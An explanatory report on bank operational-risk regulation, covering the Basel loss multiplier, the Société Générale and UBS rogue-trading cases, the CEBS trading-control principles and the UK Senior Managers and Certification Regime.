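A regulator that leaves past losses out of the formula sets the multiplier at 1 for every bank. In the example above, the €2 billion fraud would then not raise the multiplier, and it could slightly lower the capital requirement. If the bank set the loss against a €3 billion trading profit, its business indicator would fall by about €0.7 billion for three years, and its capital requirement by €0.1 billion.

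The EU's 2024 regulation fixed the multiplier, citing equal treatment across member states and a simpler calculation. According to Forvis Mazars' *Understanding Basel 3.1*, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, kept it at 1 despite objections, arguing that past losses do not predict future ones well. Competition between financial centres probably mattered as well. The PRA's *PS1/26* attributes a year's delay in the wider Basel package partly to uncertainty over when other countries would act and partly to concerns about competitiveness and growth.

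In 2023 US regulators proposed to keep the multiplier but never let it fall below 1, so a bank's loss history could raise its requirement but not reduce it. They withdrew that plan in March 2026, and loss history plays no part in its replacement, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Under the new plan, according to another law firm's memo, Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), the formula would be compulsory only for the largest and most international banks, broadly those with at least $700 billion in assets. These banks would also get a 70 per cent discount on net income from investment management, investment services and some treasury services when they calculate the business indicator.

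The discount partly restores the distinction between business lines that the Basel Committee had dropped. A dollar earned from managing clients' investments would count as 30 cents, while a dollar from trading would count in full. The requirement would at least fall more heavily on banks where a rogue trader could do the most damage, though it would not depend on how well they control their traders.

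Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposes the plan. It argues that the regulators have not shown the Basel Committee's operational risk requirement to be excessive, and that they estimated the plan's effects largely from data collected in 2023 for a different proposal. Federal Reserve staff defend the overall level of capital in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026). The Fed also sets part of each large bank's capital requirement using stress tests, which estimate what the bank would lose in a severe recession. It plans to cut the operational and trading losses it assumes in those tests, while the new formula adds a charge for them. The staff therefore expect total requirements for these risks to stay about the same.

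These positions are compatible because Better Markets compares the proposal with the international standard, while the Fed's staff compare it with what US banks hold now. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress she expected the Fed to finalise the rules that month, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*. Until new rules take effect, the AMA remains part of US capital regulation, ten years after the Basel Committee proposed abolishing it.

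Even where the multiplier is fixed, the Committee requires banks with a business indicator above €1 billion to publish their annual losses for each of the past ten years, so investors can see a large fraud that the capital formula leaves out. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* notes that US banks would still have to collect loss data and keep an independent operational risk function.

### Whether past losses predict future ones

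The case for fixing the multiplier at 1 depends heavily on whether a bank's past losses help predict its future ones. Travis Hill, then vice-chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, doubted that they do. *Does Basel’s op risk internal loss multiplier add up?* quotes him as saying of the 2023 plan, "I suspect the proposal overstates our ability to understand and predict operational risk." The PRA made a similar argument.

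In *The Information Value of Past Losses in Operational Risk* (2023), however, Fed staff members Filippo Curti and Marco Migueis found that past losses help to predict future ones even after accounting for a wide range of banks' financial characteristics, according to the Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026). They suggest that losses reflect things outsiders cannot easily measure, such as the quality of controls and the appetite for risk. If so, a regulator who fixes the multiplier at 1 discards useful information about the conditions that allow rogue trading.

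But the same study gives less support to the multiplier as the Committee designed it. Curti and Migueis found that the number of past losses is generally a better predictor than their size, probably because the number is more stable from year to year. The loss component uses only the total amount lost. A bank with 10,000 losses of €20,000 each gets the same figure as a bank with a single loss of €200 million, although the first has a much clearer pattern of failure. Most operational losses are routine, so evidence about them may not hold for rogue trading.

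When frauds are rare, a past fraud is much stronger evidence of how careful a bank is than a clean record. Suppose half of all banks are careful and suffer a huge trading fraud once every 200 years on average, while the other half are careless and suffer one every 50 years. Over ten years, about 5 per cent of the careful banks and 18 per cent of the careless ones will have one. A supervisor who knows nothing else about a bank should raise the estimated chance that it is careless from 50 per cent to 79 per cent if it has had a fraud in that time, but lower it only to 46 per cent if it has not.

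On those assumptions, a regulator should take a large fraud seriously but give a bank almost no credit for not having had one. The abandoned US proposal of 2023 came closest to this, because a bank's loss history could raise its capital requirement but not lower it. The calculation assumes that a careless bank stays careless, but many banks replace managers and rebuild controls after a scandal.

The Risk Accounting Standards Board, which promotes common methods for measuring operational risk, suggests looking at controls directly. It wants US regulators to run a trial in which banks report standard facts such as failed control tests, near misses and unresolved audit findings. At Barings, the unresolved findings would have included the auditors' advice to take the back office away from Nick Leeson. The Board would not let the results change capital requirements automatically. That seems wise,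 since an automatic link would give managers a reason to mark audit findings as resolved without fixing the problems.

### Adding capital for one bank

The capital formulas make up Pillar 1 of the Basel rules. Under Pillar 2, a bank assesses how much capital it needs for all its risks, and its supervisor reviews that assessment along with the bank's controls and management. If the supervisor thinks the formulas leave something out, it can require more capital from that bank alone.

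Australia uses this approach alongside a formula that ignores past losses. In May 2018 the country's bank supervisor, APRA, added A$1 billion to Commonwealth Bank of Australia's minimum capital requirement after an inquiry found serious weaknesses in the bank's governance, culture and accountability. APRA halved the extra amount in 2020 and removed it in 2022, as the bank made the improvements it had promised. The executives who funded those improvements could therefore see the capital requirement fall within a few years, a reward that neither the AMA nor the loss multiplier offers for preventing a rare fraud.

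In the UK, the PRA is revising its bank-specific requirements as it introduces the new formulas, and has said it will adjust those requirements to avoid counting the same risk twice. The first phase of changes takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a second will examine the methods for particular risks, according to Grant Thornton's *Pillar 2A Phase 1*. Mok (2026), in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes*, reports that higher requirements under the standard formulas could erode the relief Barclays gets from its bank-specific requirements, while Lloyds expects to benefit twice.

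A supervisor can impose an extra requirement of this kind before weak controls cause a loss, but only if it notices them. The French Banking Commission's review of Société Générale in 2007 did not uncover the fraud already under way there. The requirement also depends a good deal on the supervisor's judgement, and a bank may reasonably complain that a rival with similar weaknesses has escaped it.

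## European guidance on trading controls after Société Générale, and the UBS loss

After a rogue trader cost Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008, European supervisors went back to prescribing controls, as the Basel Committee had done in 1994. This time they could work from detailed reconstructions, by the bank's inspectors and the French regulator, of how the trader had got past the checks. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), in which EU bank regulators agreed common practice until 2011, published 17 principles in October 2010 and expected national regulators to apply them by 30 June 2011. Eleven weeks after that deadline, the Swiss bank UBS discovered that a trader in London had lost $2.3 billion by similar methods.

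### How Jérôme Kerviel hid his positions

Kerviel's job at Société Générale was to trade turbo warrants, a type of option the bank sold to clients, and to hedge them so that the bank kept little exposure to the market. From 2005 he also bet on whether prices would rise or fall, at first mainly in individual shares and from early 2007 in stock index futures on an enormous scale. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's inspectors, describes his methods.

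He mostly entered false trades that offset the real ones, and the inspectors counted 947. To hide gains he had already made, he recorded pairs of false purchases and sales at different prices. In one pair he "bought" about 2.27 million shares in a solar company at €63 and "sold" them at €53, which created a false loss of €22.7 million and left no open position. He also posted adjustments to the value of his portfolio, which other staff checked only at the end of each month.

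Kerviel's false trades lasted because he gave many of them a start date well in the future. By market custom, banks confirm such trades only a few days before they start, so he had time to cancel and replace each one.

Kerviel's bet against share indices reached €28 billion at the end of June 2007. He closed it in August, built another that reached €30 billion by the end of October, and ended the year with €1.5 billion in gains that the bank did not know about. A profit of that size would have revealed the positions as surely as a loss. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he bought €49 billion of index futures. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing them, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the 2007 gains.

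Kerviel disclosed some of the profit, reporting earnings of €43 million for 2007, of which €25 million supposedly came from trading on the bank's own account. The inspectors calculated that his authorised trading of that kind had earned about €3 million. According to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), he had received a bonus of €60,000 for 2006, asked for €600,000 for 2007 and obtained €300,000.

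### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors found 74 e-mails in which control staff had raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not establish a link for the other ten. In July 2007, for example, staff noticed a trade with a face value of €7 billion against a customer that did not exist.

Few of the people who handled these alerts broke the bank's rules. The inspectors found only three lapses in controls that might have exposed the fraud. Staff had instructions to clear discrepancies, and Kerviel helped them by cancelling or correcting the suspect trade. Nothing required them to check whether his explanation was true or to tell a superior that the sum was large. He supported his answers with forged e-mails seven times. He also varied his false trades, so that different teams dealt with them and few people saw more than one kind.

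Kerviel's managers also had warnings. Two of them heard in April and May 2007 that his explanations for accounting differences did not make sense, and did nothing. In July the overall head of his desk learned that Kerviel's main portfolio had borrowed €500 million twice. In November the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank about his strategy, mentioning the purchase of 6,000 futures worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours. The compliance department passed on Kerviel's reply.

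Supervision was weakest when Kerviel was building his first large position. His direct manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank did not replace him until April. In March, Kerviel approved the results of his own main portfolio. The new manager had no experience of running a trading desk. He checked the desk's net position against its €125 million limit each day, but Kerviel's false trades kept that figure under the limit.

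The bank also lacked obvious checks on cancelled trades, trades with delayed start dates and positions with very large face values. The fraud came to light when accounting staff calculated how much capital the bank needed against the risk that Kerviel's customers would not pay, because invented customers also added to that requirement.

### What the French regulator penalised

On 3 July 2008 the French Banking Commission reprimanded Société Générale and fined it €4 million, less than a thousandth of the loss. Its decision, published in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), went further than the bank's inspectors in blaming the control system. The Commission held that failures lasting a year could not be a series of individual mistakes.

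It found that control staff had too little awareness of fraud and gave priority to clearing anomalies. They worked product by product and had no tool to show how many anomalies came from one trader. The middle office, which checks traders' positions and results before the back office settles them, included assistants who were independent of the traders only on paper. The bank's inspectors had found that one such assistant entered almost 15 per cent of Kerviel's false trades. They suspected collusion but could not question him, and left the matter to the courts.

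The Banking Commission also objected to the desk's limits, which applied only to net positions at the end of the day. The bank replied that net limits are suitable for monitoring market risk. The Commission accepted that they can be, but said they do not reveal very large transactions, which carry operational risk whether or not they offset each other. The desk had often exceeded its limits, which the bank treated as warnings rather than ceilings.

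Traders on the desk could create, change and delete trades in the computer system. Société Générale had a project to remove that ability, but it was not due to reach the desk until 2008. The bank had also recruited many control staff, but it assigned most of them to activities it considered more complex and risky. Internal auditors had recommended stronger checks on confirmations and cancelled trades, but, as at Barings, little had changed yet.

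The Commission ruled that the bank could not excuse itself by saying that its executives were unaware of these gaps, but it did not penalise any of those executives. It took account of how quickly the bank had started repairs. It may also have shown restraint because it had seen part of the problem earlier and had not made sure that the bank fixed it. Finextra's *Government report alleges risk and security failures at SocGen* reported that the Commission had recommended tightening the security of operations after its own inspections in 2006 and 2007.

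### How other banks and regulators reacted

Between mid-February and the end of March 2008, 17 European supervisors asked about 100 banking groups what had gone wrong and whether it could happen to them. The results appeared in CEBS's *Reactions to the Société Générale loss event* (2008). The banks blamed five things:

- poor separation between front, middle and back offices
- weak computer controls, including over passwords and deleted trades
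- neglected routines, such as two-week holidays and confirmations
- monitoring that looked only at net amounts
- a failure to act on warnings, including those from Eurex

The banks all thought a loss of that size very unlikely at their own firm. Some said their controls would catch such a trader early, and others said they did not do that kind of trading. These answers are weak evidence, since Société Générale would probably have given the same ones in 2007. CEBS observed that banks which had recently suffered smaller frauds seemed better placed to see what needed improving. Most of the other banks were reviewing their controls anyway, and mainly had in mind what CEBS called "good old" tools, such as having a second person check each transaction. Some banks estimated that adding the loss to their AMA models would raise their capital requirement by up to 20 per cent.

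UK and US regulators issued advice within months. In March 2008 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the UK's single financial regulator until 2013, devoted an issue of its Market Watch newsletter to rogue trading. It covered front-office culture, trading limits and whether control staff were willing to challenge traders, and a later issue added lessons from discussions with firms. In April FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, published Regulatory Notice 08-18, a set of sound practices that included compulsory holidays and scrutiny of cancelled trades. Neither document created new binding rules.

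### Governance: principles 1 to 5

CEBS moved more slowly, putting draft guidelines out for comment in December 2009. It received 13 responses and held a public hearing. Most respondents supported the aim, but some found the detail too prescriptive. CEBS revised the draft, described the changes in its *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010), and then consulted again for a month. Malta's regulator, the MFSA, later adopted the 17 principles with light changes as its *Principles for the Management of Operational Risk in Market-Related Activities* (2011).

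Under Principle 1, directors and senior managers should know the operational risks in trading and maintain an organisation that can control them. This addressed the ignorance of Société Générale's executives and the way its control teams divided up the work. The draft had asked for "full awareness" and demanded that banks "guarantee" the separation of duties. CEBS deleted "full" and changed "guarantee" to "provide for".

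Principle 2 concerns culture in the front office. Kerviel's managers had tolerated intraday bets that had nothing to do with his job, and had raised his reluctance to take holidays four times without result. CEBS wanted traders to take two consecutive weeks off, the measure that Krawiec favoured. After respondents said this might conflict with national law, CEBS allowed a "desk holiday", in which the trader may come to work but cannot use front-office systems. This weakened the measure only slightly, because the trader still cannot replace false trades.

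Principle 3, the most important of the group, covers whether managers and control staff have the "understanding, skill, authority and incentive" to challenge traders. Société Générale had fallen short on most of these. Under Principle 4, a bank should count operational risk when it judges the performance of a person or business unit. Respondents warned that this could discourage staff from reporting losses, as capital charges on business units also can. CEBS thought banks could counteract the effect with other controls, and kept the principle.

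Principle 5 calls for active efforts against fraud, which Société Générale's control staff had not seen as part of their work. The draft mentioned regular fraud testing, and one respondent feared this meant planting fictitious deals in live systems, which could itself cause losses. CEBS explained that it did not expect such tests regularly. The concern was reasonable, but occasionally planting a fictitious trade is one of the few ways to learn, before a real fraud, whether staff will act on what they find.

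### Internal controls: principles 6 to 15

The second group contains most of the day-to-day checks. Principle 6 limits traders to the business their bank has authorised. Principles 7 and 8 are more general and cover contracts and dealing outside the trading room or trading hours.

Under Principle 9, a bank should record every position, cash flow and calculation connected with a trade, with an audit trail. An investigator could then follow a false trade even after a trader has cancelled it. Banks complained about the cost of systems that could produce such a trail at any moment. CEBS agreed that banks did not need a "push-button" trail, as long as they could trace a transaction back in suitable detail.

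Under Principle 10, institutions should have controls over traders' relationships with the firms they deal with. Kerviel's futures broker, Fimat, belonged to the Société Générale group. Fimat noticed that its business from him was growing fast and opened an inquiry in November 2007, but its managers decided it was too early to contact the bank.

The concession on Principle 11, which covers confirmation, settlement and reconciliation, was probably the most harmful. The draft said that control staff should carry out these tasks without involving the front office. Respondents replied that nobody can sort out a disputed trade without talking to the people who made it. CEBS conceded the point but insisted that control staff remain accountable for the result. The banks' objection was reasonable, since most discrepancies are honest mistakes that the trader can explain quickly. But Kerviel avoided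 detection by explaining away discrepancies, so staff who may ask the trader also need an independent way to check the answer.

Principle 12 requires banks to reconcile margin payments with the positions on their books. Respondents argued that they could not trace a margin payment to one trader, because the exchange or broker asks for a single sum, and CEBS reworded the guidance to accommodate them. At Société Générale, however, the daily statement from Fimat in Frankfurt listed margin deposits by account, and one account served only Kerviel's main portfolio, but the staff who arranged the deposits looked at the total. That portfolio accounted for about a quarter of his division's margin deposits at Fimat from April 2007, and for up to 60 per cent in early November.

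Principle 13 covers general monitoring, including the source of unusual profits. Principle 14 addresses the problem of net limits by asking banks to control the face value of transactions. Some respondents said they could not monitor fraud risk in real time or trader by trader. CEBS removed a reference to single traders from the draft, but noted that rogue trading is usually the work of one person and that banks should consider controls at that level. MLex's *Committee of European Banking Supervisors Statement* (2010) still listed limits on what each trader could buy and sell among the main requirements of the final text.

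Principle 15, on the security of trading systems, addressed both the editing rights of Kerviel's desk and the poor password controls that banks had mentioned in the survey.

### Reporting: principles 16 and 17

The last two principles address the 74 alerts. Under Principle 16, a bank's reports should warn managers of suspicious trades and serious incidents, and under Principle 17, each report should suit its recipient. Société Générale produced a monthly breakdown of what each portfolio cost in margin deposits, which would have shown that Kerviel's was abnormally high, but it went only to a manager five levels above him, who was too senior to study such figures in detail. Respondents also objected to an example that called for performance indicators on individual traders, and CEBS deleted it.

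CEBS published the final text as *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities* (2010). It set a deadline six months later than the December 2010 date in CEBS's *Consultation on Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities*. The guidelines were not law, but national regulators had to apply them or explain why they had not. Smaller banks could use simpler methods.

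The IOR (2010), a professional institute for operational risk managers, was pleased that CEBS had accepted many of its suggestions but regretted that CEBS had not always adopted more specific wording aimed at "frequent shortcomings in firms' practices". Sam Lee, head of operational risk in Europe at Royal Bank of Canada, called the paper useful but a "starting point", according to *Cebs issues finalised guidelines on op risk in market activities*. He thought it left room for national regulators to go further.

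The Basel Committee issued 11 principles of its own in June 2011. They cover operational risk across the whole bank, so they are broader than the CEBS guidelines and much less specific about trading desks. The Committee revised them in March 2021, after a review of 60 large banks found that many had not fully implemented them, and added a principle on information technology.

### The UBS loss

Kweku Adoboli traded exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of investments and trade like shares, at UBS in London. His desk's limit on net exposure was $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. He took far larger positions in stock index futures and hid them with false trades. These included internal trades with nobody on the other side and fund trades with delayed settlement dates, much like Kerviel's. He also booked real trades late. UBS discovered the positions on 14 September 2011.

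An independent investigation found that he had used such methods since December 2008, though on a much smaller scale at first. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) mainly covers the last three and a half months. The Swiss regulator, FINMA (2012), published its own findings at the same time. The FSA judged UBS against two of its general rules, one on skill and care and the other on risk management. It did not mention the CEBS guidelines, but nearly every failure the two regulators described falls under one of the 17 principles.

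| What failed at UBS | CEBS principle |
|---|---|
| The desk moved to a supervisor in New York in April 2011, and managers were unsure who was responsible for what | 1 (organisation) |
| The desk broke its limits four times between 23 June and 15 July without discipline | 2 (culture) and 6 (authorised trading) |
| Operations staff saw their job as helping traders to clear discrepancies | 3 (challenge) and 11 (reconciliation) |
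| UBS gave pay rises and bonuses to a trader who had repeatedly broken compliance rules | 4 (performance) |
| The system accepted internal futures trades that did not name the other side | 11 (confirmation) and 15 (systems) |
| Nobody looked into a rise in revenue from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million by the second quarter of 2011 | 13 (monitoring) |
| No automatic filter picked out trades that were very large or far from the market price | 10 (pricing) and 14 (face value) |
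| Reports on cancelled and late fund trades went to the previous supervisor | 16 (warnings) and 17 (recipients) |

On one of the four occasions when the desk exceeded its limits, Adoboli told his manager that he had made $6 million from a position of more than $200 million. According to FINMA, the manager congratulated him and only later reminded him that he needed permission. The report on cancelled, changed and late futures trades did not work until 26 August 2011, and from then on it went only to the traders themselves.

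UBS's reconciliations did find the false trades, and from June 2011 the unexplained amounts sometimes exceeded $1 billion. Adoboli said he had been too busy to book trades properly, or that the losses on the screen were errors he would soon correct. In August he asked the finance staff to leave $1.6 billion of profits and losses out of the daily results, and a junior employee did not adequately challenge the requests. On 24 August, three weeks before UBS discovered the loss, a risk committee discussed a discrepancy of 209 million Swiss francs and concluded that no money was at risk.

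### Who paid for it

The FSA fined UBS £29.7 million in November 2012, about 2 per cent of the loss. It started from £42.4 million, which was 15 per cent of the trading division's revenue over the previous year, and took off 30 per cent because UBS settled early. The FSA had fined the bank £8 million in 2009 for similar weaknesses in its London wealth management business, and it criticised UBS for not properly considering whether the lessons from that case applied elsewhere.

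FINMA banned UBS's investment bank from making acquisitions and required approval for new activities that would make its operations more complex. It also capped the risk-weighted assets of the investment bank and the London branch, and lowered the caps over time. An independent investigator would check that UBS carried out its corrective measures, and an audit firm would later test whether they worked. FINMA was still considering whether to require more capital for operational risk. These measures probably mattered more to UBS than the fine, because they limited how much the investment bank could earn and gave managers a reason to finish the corrective work.

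Oswald Grübel, the chief executive, resigned ten days after the discovery, and the two heads of the equities business followed in October. UBS took back bonuses and withheld half of the deferred pay of employees involved in the events. According to the FSA, this came to more than £34 million, which exceeded the fine it imposed on the bank. Neither the FSA nor FINMA announced a penalty against any manager when they closed their cases against UBS.

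A London jury convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting, and the judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over conduct regulation from the FSA in 2013, later banned him from the industry. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2015) records that he held regulatory approval for a customer-facing role from November 2007 until the day after the fraud was discovered, so he was an approved person throughout it.

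### Were the controls wrong, or the people running them?

One explanation is that the guidance was sound but UBS had not carried it out. UBS's failures matched the CEBS principles closely enough to support this, and the timing also fits. When the loss surfaced, the final guidelines were 11 months old, the deadline for implementing them had passed only 11 weeks earlier, and national regulators still had to turn them into local expectations. UBS was also still fixing its controls. In July 2011 its internal auditors reported a significant weakness in the alerts sent to supervisors, and gave managers until the end of December to fix it.

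But UBS had known about most of these weaknesses for three years. In July 2008 it reviewed its exposure to rogue trading, using the FSA's newsletter of that March. The reviewers found that reports on cancelled trades were ineffective, that supervisors lacked good information and that control staff were not challenging traders enough. They found no gap that a trader could exploit over a long period, but they suggested reviewing the exchange-traded funds business separately. The FSA was satisfied with the bank's plans.

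In a second review in December 2010, the reviewers declared the main problems solved. A new computer system now sent alerts to supervisors, and UBS had dealt with the lack of challenge through "communication and training". The reviewers dropped the separate look at exchange-traded funds because internal auditors had recently covered the desk. But an audit in June 2010 had found that desk supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed, and rated the issue medium risk. The auditors could close such issues by reviewing documents, without testing the fix, and did not have to tell the board's committees.

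This history suggests instead that written controls fail when the people who run them defer to a profitable trader. A bank can more easily prove that it has installed an alert or held a training course than that a junior employee will refuse a request from a trader whose desk is having its best year. At UBS, some middle-office staff hoped to move to the front office, and the investigators thought this might have led them to side with it.

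Deference is only part of the explanation. Junior operations staff at UBS expected Adoboli's desk to produce many discrepancies, so they stopped seeing them as a warning. At Société Générale, the middle office was short of staff while trading volumes doubled, and it was told to clear anomalies quickly. An overworked clerk may accept a bad explanation even from a trader with no special standing.

The two cases are also one-sided evidence of how well controls work, because when a back office catches a false trade on the first day, the bank has little to report and regulators have no reason to publish an investigation. Banks may have stopped many would-be rogue traders with the same confirmations and reconciliations that failed at UBS.

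Both explanations are partly right, but they apply to different controls. Some checks do not require anyone to confront a trader. A system can reject an internal trade without a counterparty, and a bank can lock a trader out for two weeks. Société Générale and UBS lacked several such checks, and written guidance can fix that because an inspector can see whether they exist. Challenging a trader's explanation depends on the judgement and incentives of staff and their managers, which UBS had already tried to improve through instructions. Its line managers had little reason to scrutinise a desk whose revenue was rising so fast, and FINMA found that they were unsure what supervising it required of them.

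## How the UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime works

When the British and Swiss regulators closed their cases against UBS over Kweku Adoboli's trading, neither announced a penalty against any manager. The UK could already punish senior people for poor supervision. Courts could disqualify company directors, and the FSA could discipline anyone it had approved to work in finance, but both powers proved weak against the heads of large banks. A stronger system, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), took effect for banks in March 2016.

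### The Barings directors in court

A UK court must disqualify a director of an insolvent company if their conduct makes them unfit to run a company. The government brought such a case against former directors of Barings, and the High Court decided it in November 1998 in *In Re Barings Plc* (No 5).

Mr Justice Jonathan Parker said that directors must keep learning enough about the business to do their jobs properly. They may delegate work and, within reason, trust the people who do it, but they must still supervise them. How much supervision is enough depends on the facts and on the director's role. Executives in a rogue trading case can usually say truthfully that they left the details to others and never saw the false trades, but he did not accept this as a complete answer. The Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal, and the law firm Mills & Reeve's *Disqualification of non-executive director*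 (2022) calls the rule on delegation well settled.

The rule was sound, but the law behind it applied narrowly. The court's duty to disqualify depends on insolvency, so it did not arise at Société Générale or UBS, which both survived. Disqualification stops a person from running companies but does not in itself bar them from a well-paid job at a bank. The judgment also came nearly four years after the collapse.

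### The Approved Persons Regime and John Pottage

Under the Approved Persons Regime, a firm could not give anyone a "controlled function", such as director, until the FSA had approved them. Approved persons had to follow professional standards called statements of principle. The FSA could act against them for breaking one, or for being knowingly involved in a breach by the firm, whether or not the firm had failed. In 2015 banks and the largest investment firms had about 35,000 approved persons, according to HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015).

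The FSA tried to use the regime against John Pottage, who ran UBS's UK wealth management business. Employees there had made unauthorised trades through client accounts, which led to UBS's £8 million fine in 2009 and more than $42.4 million in compensation for customers. Nobody alleged that Pottage took part. The FSA fined him £100,000 for being too slow to see that the controls needed a complete overhaul. He was reportedly the first person it had fined for failing to supervise others, according to the law firm RPC's *FSA's insistence on senior management responsibility tested before the Tribunal*.

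Pottage took the case to the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the regulator's decisions, and won in April 2012. According to the Law Society Gazette, the tribunal found that he had identified serious flaws and acted on them within a reasonable time. In a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the tribunal said that an approved person breaks the rules only if "personally culpable", so a failure in the business they run does not prove a breach on its own.

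Pottage won his case because the tribunal found his actions reasonable. He was the chief executive, so there was no doubt about who was in charge, and a clearer job description would not have changed the result. The case therefore does not prove, as people often claim, that the old regime could not reach senior managers.

### The accountability firewall

Two months later a scandal broke over traders at several banks manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark for the interest rates at which banks lend to each other. In July 2012 Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, with ten members drawn from both Houses, to examine the conduct of banks. The Commission also had the financial crisis in mind, in which taxpayers' cash outlay on rescuing UK banks peaked at £133 billion.

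The SM&CR grew out of the Commission's work, so it was much more a response to the financial crisis and LIBOR than to rogue trading. When the Commission listed recent scandals, it named the rescues of the banks RBS and HBOS, the mis-selling of payment protection insurance, and LIBOR.

*Changing banking for good* (2013), the report of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, called the Approved Persons Regime "a complex and confused mess". The regime worked mostly as an entrance check and did not define what each executive was responsible for. Top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to committee decisions. The Commission called this an "accountability firewall" of collective responsibility, which regulators had rarely been able to get through.

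That description fits Barings, where nobody accepted responsibility for Leeson. The Commission argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", and proposed assigning every key activity and risk to one senior person, who would remain responsible even after delegating the work or taking a decision to a committee.

The Commission also thought that regulators had not tried hard enough. It noted that insider trading prosecutions had become more effective mainly because the authorities committed time and money to them, and less because the law had changed. Regulators already had the powers to fine and ban bankers but had seldom used them against senior people.

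### Approving senior managers and dividing up the bank

Parliament enacted most of the Commission's plan for individuals in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, and the new regime started on 7 March 2016. A bank must get approval from the PRA or the FCA before appointing anyone to a senior management function. These functions include the chief executive, the finance director, the chief risk officer, the heads of compliance and internal audit, and the heads of major business areas. Non-executive directors need approval only if they have specific responsibilities, such as chairing the board or one of its main committees.

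This is a much smaller group than before. The Treasury estimated that 340 banks and large investment firms would have 3,100 senior managers, or about nine each. Regulators can therefore examine each candidate more closely. They can attach conditions or a time limit to an approval, and the FCA can later change its terms without a request from the bank.

The regulators publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, which the bank must divide among its senior managers. One covers the bank's compliance with the certification rules for other staff. At banks that trade with their own money, another covers that trading. The purpose is to ensure that no important job is left without an executive responsible for it.

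Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities recording what they are accountable for. The bank submits it with the application for approval and sends a new version whenever the job changes significantly. Before the regime started, the employment law firm Doyle Clayton predicted in *Plus ça change* that these statements would be "the subject of intense negotiations", since executives have good reason to keep the wording narrow.

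The bank must also draw up a responsibilities map showing its whole management structure and who is responsible for each part. An inspector can compare the map with the individual statements to look for gaps or overlaps. To draw up a map, UBS would at least have had to decide who was responsible for Adoboli's desk after it moved to a supervisor in New York.

Changes of manager are another weak point. The Commission wanted departing managers to write a certificate explaining how they had done the job and what problems remained. Under the final rules, the FCA considers whether a senior manager took reasonable steps to arrange an orderly handover. In 2017 one respondent asked the FCA to drop this consideration, arguing that many executives leave on bad terms. The FCA refused, but accepted in its *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) that its expectations would vary from case to case.

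### Certification, conduct rules and references

Most traders are not senior managers, so the regulators no longer approve them individually. Instead, the bank must certify that they are fit and proper when it hires them and at least once a year afterwards. Certification covers any role in which a person could seriously harm the bank or its customers. The Treasury expected about 32,000 people at banks and large investment firms to need certification.

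The Commission wanted banks to vet their own traders so that they could not leave the monitoring of staff to the regulator. The Treasury also argued that checking staff every year would be better than checking them only on entry. Both arguments depend on a bank being willing to refuse a certificate to a trader who makes it a lot of money, and the pay rises UBS gave Adoboli are a reason to doubt that it would be.

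Regulators can also set conduct rules and discipline individuals who break them. The general rules apply to most bank employees, apart from those in purely support roles, and require things such as integrity and due skill and care. Senior managers have four more. They must:

- take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively
- take reasonable steps to make sure it complies with regulation
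- delegate only to suitable people, and oversee how those people do the work
- tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to know

The third rule turns the principle from the Barings judgment into a regulatory duty, which applies whether or not the bank becomes insolvent. Lawyers have disagreed about how far the first two rules extend. DWF's *Consumer duty enforcement* (2022) argued that a senior manager's responsibility under those two rules can go beyond the statement of responsibilities. If so, an executive gains less from negotiating a narrow statement.

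The last component is the regulatory reference. The Commission had asked regulators to explore whether banks could tell a prospective employer about a disciplinary dismissal, though it foresaw legal difficulties. Since March 2017, a bank hiring a senior manager or certified person has had to request references from the person's employers over the past six years, and these must disclose relevant misconduct. The bank can then learn that a trader has a record of breaking limits, but only if a former employer detected the breaches.

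The SM&CR first covered about 900 banks, building societies and credit unions. The government later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms, tens of thousands in all. In July 2025 the government and regulators announced plans to make the regime less burdensome. Campaigners at the Transparency Task Force opposed the plans.

### The duty of responsibility

A regulator can discipline a senior manager for breaking a conduct rule or for being knowingly involved in a breach by the firm. Since 10 May 2016 it has also been able to use the duty of responsibility. Under this duty, according to the enforcement manual, the FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, the regulator must show three things:

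1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The senior manager was responsible, at that time, for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
3. The senior manager did not take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

In a case against a manager, the regulator has to prove that the bank broke the rules, even if the bank has already admitted it. Banks often settle to get a discount on the fine, and a manager who took no part in the settlement can still argue that the bank did nothing wrong.

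To establish what a senior manager was responsible for, the FCA starts with the statement of responsibilities and the firm's responsibilities map. It also looks at how the firm worked in practice, for which it can use emails, minutes, phone recordings and organisation charts, and it considers joint responsibilities and matrix structures like the one at Barings. An executive who ran a trading desk in practice cannot avoid responsibility for it by leaving it out of the statement or the map.

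The third point decides most of the difficult cases. The test is what a competent senior manager would have done at that time, in that job and in those circumstances. The words "at that time" are meant to protect managers from being judged in hindsight, since a false trade looks obvious once it has been discovered.

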